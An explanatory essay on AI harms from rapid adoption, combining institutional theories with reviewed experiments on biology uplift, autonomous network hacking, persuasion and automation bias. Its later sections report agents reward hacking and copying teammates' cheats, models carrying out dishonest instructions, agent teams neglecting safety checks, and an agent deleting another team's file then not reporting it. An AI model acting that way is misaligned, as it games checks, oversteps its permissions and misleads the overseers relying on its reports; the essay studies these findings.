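Some people argue that AI could do serious harm just by working as intended in a great many places at once, even if nobody ever released a better model. Unlike arguments about cascading errors, lone attackers or reckless races, this one doesn't depend on a person or system going wrong. Axios, in *AI is changing the world faster than most realize* (2025), wrote that AI could shake up people's jobs and lives even if it "froze in place right now". Axios added that a freeze was next to impossible, but imagining one helps to separate the effects of AI spreading from the effects of AI improving.

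Axios gave no argument for the claim, but one is easy to reconstruct. AI systems can already do many things that few people use them for, so use would keep spreading even if the systems stopped improving. Laws, schools, offices and habits can only change so fast. When use spreads faster than they can adapt, people get hurt. The evidence for the early steps is fairly good, and most of the serious disagreement is about the last.

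### What present systems could already do

An essay published by O'Reilly reports that about a year after the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using them. Most people had access to better AI than they used. The blog post *Looking Ahead to 2026* calls this kind of gap "model overhang", meaning that AI's capabilities have grown faster than people's ability to get real work out of them. Halfway through 2026, Nielsen (2026) found in *2026 AI and UX Predictions* that AI was developing faster than expected and its usability was lagging behind.

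Some of this unused capability may not exist. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against inferring capability from test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers spend much of their time on other things. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

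These examples involve much weaker systems than those of late 2026, so a freeze now would leave more unused capability than a freeze at the time. People can also accept this argument while distrusting predictions about AI. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport is tired of forecasts of mass job loss but thinks the effects of existing technologies are already enough to worry about.

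### Whether use would keep spreading

The history of electricity suggests that AI would keep changing society even if it stopped improving. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economist Paul David, who found that the productivity benefits of electric power took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole building around a production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently. Motors also improved during those decades, so the example doesn't show exactly what would happen if AI stopped improving, but much of the delay came from the time it took to reorganize factories.

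Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods from the applications that companies build with them. If only the methods stopped improving, companies would keep turning existing models into better products for years, and most users would probably not notice that progress on the methods had stopped.

Some of today's change, however, depends on the expectation that AI will keep improving. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI, and not only from the AI itself. This works like a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw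 their money and make it fail. If everyone knew that AI had stopped improving, this kind of disruption would fade, but uses of AI that already pay for themselves would continue to spread.

### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

In his 1922 book *Social Change*, the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that tools and machines change first, and the laws and customs people need to live with them follow after a delay. He called this "cultural lag". His main example was industrial accidents. Dangerous machinery filled American factories in the late nineteenth century, but an injured worker still had to sue the employer under legal rules from an age of small workshops. Most states only passed workers' compensation laws in the 1910s, so for decades workers and their families bore most of the cost of accidents.

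Rules sometimes arrive early, and old rules often cover new cases, although Ogburn's theory makes it sound as if society always has to catch up with technology. Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI-related bills in US state legislatures in 2024, and note that most high-risk industries already have regulations that apply whether or not a company uses AI. It is also hard to measure a lag without first deciding what the law ought to be, which people disagree about for reasons unrelated to speed.

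The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the rate of a change can matter as much as its direction, and that governments often have more control over the rate. The Tudor and early Stuart kings tried and failed to stop English landowners from enclosing common fields to graze sheep, and later historians treated the attempt as pointless. Polanyi replied that the kings had slowed enclosure, which gave displaced people time to find another living.

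Simple arithmetic illustrates Polanyi's point. Suppose a new tool needs protective rules and habits that take 20 years to build at a steady pace. If the tool spreads steadily to everyone in 5 years, only a quarter of the protection is in place by then. If it takes 15 years, three quarters is in place. Added up over the 20 years, the gap between adoption and protection is three times as large in the fast case, although the tool is identical. The gap eventually closes in both cases because the tool stays the same. If AI stops improving, then, speed alone causes temporary harm, unless people lose something they can't easily rebuild, such as a profession whose juniors nobody trained.

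David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* describes a dilemma of control. While a technology is new, society could easily change it, but nobody can yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. If AI stopped improving, researchers could study a fixed set of systems for as long as they liked, which would make the harms easier to foresee. But those systems would still become harder to remove as more firms reorganised around them.

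Lawyers call this difficulty the "pacing problem", a term used in the title of a 2011 book by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues about the gap between new technologies and legal oversight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example from the covid pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced the results of its final trials. One possible reason is that the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Rules like this are meant to give outsiders time to prepare and object, so some of the delay is a safeguard.

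Political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon's *Ingenuity Theory* holds that societies need a certain amount of "ingenuity", meaning workable instructions for solving their problems, and may be unable to supply as much as they need. The theory is useful because it allows for societies getting better at adapting, which would raise the speed of change they can handle. AI may help them adapt as well as add to their problems.

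### A queue at an office

An institution with limited capacity can go from comfortable to overwhelmed with little warning, whereas these theories treat falling behind as gradual. Suppose a licensing office can decide 100 cases a week on average. The simplest standard queue model, M/M/1, assumes one line and one server, with cases arriving at random and independently of one another. The time needed to decide each case follows an exponential distribution, so most cases are quick and a few take very long. The office handles cases in the order they arrive, and nobody gives up waiting. If *a* cases arrive each week on average, and *a* is below 100, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(100 − *a*) weeks.

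| Arrivals a week | Average time to decision | Average number of undecided cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 week | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 week | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 120 | No stable average | Grows by about 20 a week |

When arrivals rise by a tenth, from 90 to 99, the wait becomes ten times as long. The clerks work as fast as before, but they have fewer quiet hours in which to catch up after a busy spell. (These are long-run averages. At 99 arrivals a week, an office that began with no backlog would take years to approach the one-week figure.)

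Now suppose a free AI tool makes the application form much easier to fill in. Applications rise from 90 a week to 120 and stay there, even though the tool never improves. After a year, about 1,040 cases are waiting, and a new applicant can expect to wait more than ten weeks. If the office then hires enough staff to decide 130 cases a week, the backlog shrinks by 10 a week and takes another two years to clear, so reacting a year late causes three years of delays.

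A real office could respond by charging a fee or quickly rejecting hopeless applications. The queue would also stop growing by itself once 20 applicants a week gave up, although they might be the people who most needed a licence. The office's best option would be to give its clerks the same kind of tool. If they could then decide 130 cases a week from the day arrivals rose, the average wait would stay at 0.1 week.

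So the harm depends heavily on who gets the tool first. Applicants can start using it the same evening, while the office may need a budget, a legal review and a training course. Some real journals and public offices now face surges of this kind. But the argument that a gap leads to harm depends heavily on detail, since the same tool causes three years of delays in one version of the example and none in another.

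### Bales's polycrisis model

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers what might happen if many institutions came under strain at once. The model consists of three claims, which Bales labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment. The second is that these harms will interact, and so do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total damage will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, which could mean a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

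The model depends mainly on how harms interact. Bales argues that some harms weaken society's general ability to cope with others. High unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Dealing with repeated attacks uses up money and staff, much as covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people with private doctors and gated communities may not notice the damage, or may have little reason to repair it. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

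A queue model shows how two unrelated problems could cause more delay together than the sum of their separate delays. Suppose an office that can decide 100 cases in a 40-hour week normally gets 80, and the average time to a decision is 2 hours. If AI-assisted fraud adds 9 cases a week, the average rises by about 1.6 hours, to 3.6. Nine extra disinformation complaints a week would have the same effect. If both happen at once, the office gets 98 cases a week and the average rises by 18 hours, to 20. That increase is more than five times the sum of the separate ones, although the two problems are connected only because the same clerks handle them.

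Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other kinds of damage. Bales sets such cases aside, along with the benefits of AI, to explore how things could go badly wrong. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention, and does not estimate how likely one is.

Bales assumes that change will stay slow enough for people to keep engaging with it, at least if they use AI tools and build more agile institutions. This rules out a world that AI transforms within days or weeks, but not harm from people's failure to adapt. Bales also assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. These two assumptions describe only the starting point, and may no longer hold in the catastrophes that result.

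Bales expects AI to improve rapidly and to match or exceed people at more and more tasks, so the model does not assume a freeze in AI progress. How much of the model would still hold if progress stopped depends on when it stopped. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, language models' hacking abilities were still rudimentary. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The first two claims would therefore remain largely intact if progress stopped now, but the third depends more on further progress. Of the routes to existential catastrophe that Bales describes, extreme concentration of power seems possible with roughly today's AI, but a takeover by AI systems, or a world in which they make most important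 decisions, would require more capable ones.

### Slow collapse and slow loss of influence

Kasirzadeh (2024) had already proposed a similar idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In what the paper calls accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In a way this resembles climate change, where many tiny emissions add up to a dangerous total. Most writing about existential risk focuses instead on a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) seizing control. The accumulative hypothesis doesn't require superintelligence.

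The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, household devices have become entry points for criminals, governments watch everyone, and nobody can tell real evidence from fabrications. Then a cyberattack on power grids across three continents causes blackouts, financial markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only a few weeks of severe disruption.

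The AI in this scenario is not superintelligent, but it is quite capable. It handles its own maintenance and creative development, which is one reason new jobs never appear, and it helps small laboratories create deadlier pathogens. If AI stopped improving, parts of the scenario would therefore not happen, depending on when it stopped, but the general mechanism would remain.

Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. The paper's example is covid, a local outbreak that disrupted economies everywhere. But the world economy recovered from covid, so the example is better evidence that shocks spread than that they're irreversible. A harder problem is that the paper gives no value for the threshold at which society becomes too fragile. Without one, we can't tell whether a country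 that survives ten bad years is close to collapse, and the hypothesis is consistent with either case.

Kulveit and colleagues assume much more capable AI. They argue that governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people to function. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed around 60% for over a century. If machines could do almost all work more cheaply than people, the state and the economy would keep running without most people, and the state would have less reason to look after them.

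Solving the problem in one area can make it worse in another. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money but would rely on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Nobody has to plan either outcome, because companies and countries that keep people in charge lose to those that don't.

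Chin classifies this gradual loss of control as unintentional and lists the AI's level of competence as "variable". This fits Kasirzadeh's version better than the one by Kulveit and colleagues, which requires machines that outcompete people in almost every role, including labour, decision-making and companionship. If AI stopped improving while employers still needed people for a large share of their work, workers could still strike and governments would still need their taxes. The spread of existing systems might weaken this bargaining power, but it probably would not come close to ending it.

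Jedlička's main complaint about both papers is that their feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. But people form movements, vote out governments and smash or boycott things they hate. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. That answer is weaker than they suggest, though, because rich industries have lost political fights before. Jedlička also thinks the conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive.

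### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-known case for expecting slower change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their argument is strong because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at things. They say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because people feel the effects only after companies have built products and users have changed how they work.

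Different obstacles slow each stage. Invention slows when researchers crowd into the same ideas and neglect others, as they did for decades with neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Applications often need real-world experience, which is slow and sometimes dangerous to collect. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because letting them learn by crashing would kill people. Much of a firm's knowledge is in its employees' heads, where AI can't access it, and privacy rules limit what firms can share.

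AI spreads most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Use was limited even in everyday work. A study they cite found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

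One reply is that software reaches people much faster than dynamos did. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Its users didn't have to rebuild a factory or buy a new device. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a free website is a much smaller step than buying a personal computer in the 1980s, and that what matters is how much people use it.

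Hours of use are a good measure of AI's effect on productivity but a poor measure of the strain it can put on other people. Someone who once spent five hours writing a complaint may now spend ten minutes using AI. Those ten minutes are a negligible share of that person's week, but the office that receives the complaint has to do as much work on it as before, and may receive many more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adapt slowly, which is reassuring about jobs, because a firm that takes ten years to reorganise around AI won't dismiss its staff next month. But the same slowness prevents courts and schools from protecting themselves quickly.

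Kapoor and Narayanan have since acknowledged part of this. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They instead base their case against restricting AI models on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example through better-defended hospitals and closer screening of synthetic DNA orders. They admit that the US government has been poor at this kind of ordinary policymaking, which is close to conceding that institutions adapt too slowly.

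Another criticism, made in the article *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, is that AI could differ from earlier technologies in the long run even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Narayanan and Kapoor did make a testable prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which had been far behind in early 2025. The prediction therefore still holds, but only narrowly. Even if it had failed, there would still be limits on how fast products and organisations can change.

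The essay supports the claim about disruption more than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI, even as a normal technology, to bring job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, more inequality and damage to the press and democracy, much as the Industrial Revolution brought harsh factories and new political movements. They think these harms are extremely serious, though unlikely to be existential. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss one another's work, the argument against drastic measures to control superintelligence does not count against laws on the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

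### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI keeps improving until it can replace human researchers, it would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows far faster. AI adds little to the total at first. If human researchers supply 100 units of effort and AI supplies 1, and AI's effort grows tenfold each year, the total goes from 101 to 110 in the first year, then to 200, and then to 1,100. Discoveries don't increase in proportion to effort, and some experiments can't be hurried, but growth on this scale can speed up progress even if much of the effort is wasted.

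"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates what a century of change in a decade might feel like by compressing the last hundred years into the ten after 1925. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the government would have taken a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

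The danger comes from some things speeding up more than others. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen in less time. But people can't think, argue or learn ten times faster, and elections and committee meetings would still follow their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that progress in AI software could outpace society's ability to adapt, since it wouldn't depend on building factories.

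Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits also apply here. A drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs clinical trials, so ten times as many discoveries would not necessarily change daily life ten times as fast. These limits are less reassuring about weapons, which can force a government into a decision long before they are in wide use. There is now some evidence that AI research itself is accelerating. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is still much less than a tenfold speed-up across all of technology.

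The licensing office example shows why continued improvement would be harder to manage than a freeze. Suppose better AI makes weekly arrivals grow by 10% a year from 90 cases, while the office raises its weekly capacity by 5% a year from 100. Arrivals would overtake capacity in a little over two years. If the office first expanded to 130 cases a week and then grew at the same 5%, arrivals would overtake capacity in about year eight. If AI had stopped improving and arrivals had settled at 120 a week, the same expansion would have solved the problem permanently.

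## Controlled experiments on harmful use and careless delegation

The models of attackers, races and overloaded offices all depend on quantities such as how much AI helps a beginner make something dangerous. Experiments can measure a few of these. If a researcher randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, a large difference in results between the two groups probably comes from the AI. To study AI agents, the researcher can run the same model many times under different conditions.

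### Novices in a biology laboratory

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available means. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked through 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

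The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or more than doubling it.

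The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, if AI had doubled the odds of success, so that nine or ten people in the AI group finished instead of five, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

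Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the result they registered in advance.

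The models' safety filters were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the low success rates. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show physical technique.

These results come from mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Newer models could remove some of the obstacles, particularly the wrong sequences, and people have had more practice at getting useful answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, so even a high success rate would not have shown that a novice could do the whole job at home.

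### Simulated company networks

In hacking, test results have gone out of date within months. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute had deliberately left a route into that network.

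The harder network that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into, Zero Energy, took five months to build and imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models got in every time, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

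Twelve successes in a row leave some uncertainty about the true success rate, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing the same. A bigger problem is that all twelve runs attacked the same network. They show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy, but are much weaker evidence of what share of real companies it could break into.

The safeguards were off, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other differences from a real attack. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, but no passwords. The models had no internet connection, so they could not look up help.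 The institute thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

No human hackers attempted the range for comparison, so the test doesn't measure uplift the way a biology trial does. Thesis9 points out that some news coverage compared the model's best time, just over five hours, with the five months people spent building the network, which is a different task from attacking it. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fairer, although the institute notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time or better instructions.

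In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security risks, also found a large improvement, this time on challenges based on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

Tests without safeguards are especially relevant to models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 evaluations, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but the institute cautioned that downloadable models might take longer to match the best models' more recent advances.

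### Persuasion by conversation

Someone who wants to spread lies, run a scam or swing an election needs to be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

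One version of GPT-4o moved average agreement by 11.8 points. The same average could come from many small shifts or a few large ones, so it doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. In a follow-up a month after an earlier conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Access to the largest models gave only a modest advantage in persuasion. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). The effect of a small model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies. That matched or beat an earlier version of GPT-4o. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

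The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or claims that sounded like them. Prompting models to provide information raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is worrying because a propagandist has no reason to care about accuracy, and a rule against targeting people with personal data would not restrict the most effective method.

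A follow-up paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The people included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

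| Human persuaders | AI | AI's lead, in points of agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | Normal | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Normal | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | Normal | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Normal | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Held to human speed and length | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |

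The last row bears on the difference between speed and capability. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote about 294 and started almost at once. When the researchers made the same AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead disappeared. They changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

AI also raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional fundraisers did, so its advantage extends beyond survey answers. But all these conversations were in text with people who had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign or a scammer must first get strangers to reply.

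### Telling a machine to cheat

The biology, hacking and persuasion experiments examine what someone with bad intentions could do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied whether ordinary people behave worse when a machine acts for them. In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, many rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, and others instructed a machine to report it.

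Participants could instruct the machine in three main ways. They could write explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3", choose examples of honest or dishonest reports for the machine to learn from, or set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit and leave the machine to work out the rest. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that about 95% of people were honest when they did the task themselves. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules, and between 12% and 16% were when they only set a goal.

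Someone who moves a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the machine will get it, while someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie. Moving the dial is close to recklessness, because the person knows the machine may cheat but never tells it to. Some participants surely hoped it would cheat, which is closer to intent, but the game provides no way to tell the two groups apart.

An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, found the effects whether participants chose to delegate or had to. The effects therefore can't arise only because dishonest people are keener to use a machine. However, the sums were small and nobody suffered an obvious injury. People may be more careful when a lie would hurt a patient or a customer.

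Köbis and colleagues also let people give instructions in ordinary language to a human assistant or a large language model. People did not always ask the model to cheat more than they asked the human, but the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out a fully dishonest instruction. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually didn't stop it. Some employees refuse dishonest instructions, so replacing a human assistant with AI can remove a check that the employer may never have noticed.

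### Experts who accept wrong advice

Many organisations rely on a person to check AI recommendations, but that person may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own knowledge or the evidence should lead one to reject it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). In their experiment, 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists judged about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced.

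Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the doctors who saw only sound advice. Training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped.

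Both trials used small groups and exposed them to far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but doctors who had seen the system be right many times might be less likely to catch the next mistake. A doctor who misses one wrong suggestion is at most negligent, but a hospital director who has read these results and still makes a doctor's approval the only safeguard against a serious error is much closer to reckless.

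### Teams of agents

AI agents can also leave safety to one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a single agent and, separately, a team of nine agents write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients used for testing, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients with sepsis, which would bring the average to $1,445 even if nobody else were treated, so the agents could not meet both goals.

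The researchers ran each version about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the others. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tests a model alone therefore can't tell how a team of copies will behave, and a team's good result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another.

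Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders help less often in emergencies when others are present. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agents' average advantage across all models fell from 24 points to 4.

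This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers didn't randomly assign agents to test or fix the software, and the model that classified the agents' behaviour already knew how each run had ended. With the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The evidence on remedies is stronger, because the researchers changed the teams' organisation directly. Having programmers review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped only some of the models. Naming a single safety lead who could change anyone's code worked better. Combining the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable remedy, and brought teams close to the single agents'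 results in nearly every case. These remedies count as adaptation because they did not require a better model. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, so it is unknown whether the remedies work for models from other companies.

Reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, can also spread through a group of AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

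In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying of this kind is another way errors can cluster.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of cheating by 20 models. The test, part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. In a real office this would be an accident, because nobody wanted that result.

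OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a buyer can infer little from the company's name alone. The largest differences are too big to be due to sampling chance, but small ones may mean very little. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in two of them and never in the others would score 8.0%, the same as Gemini 4 Neon.

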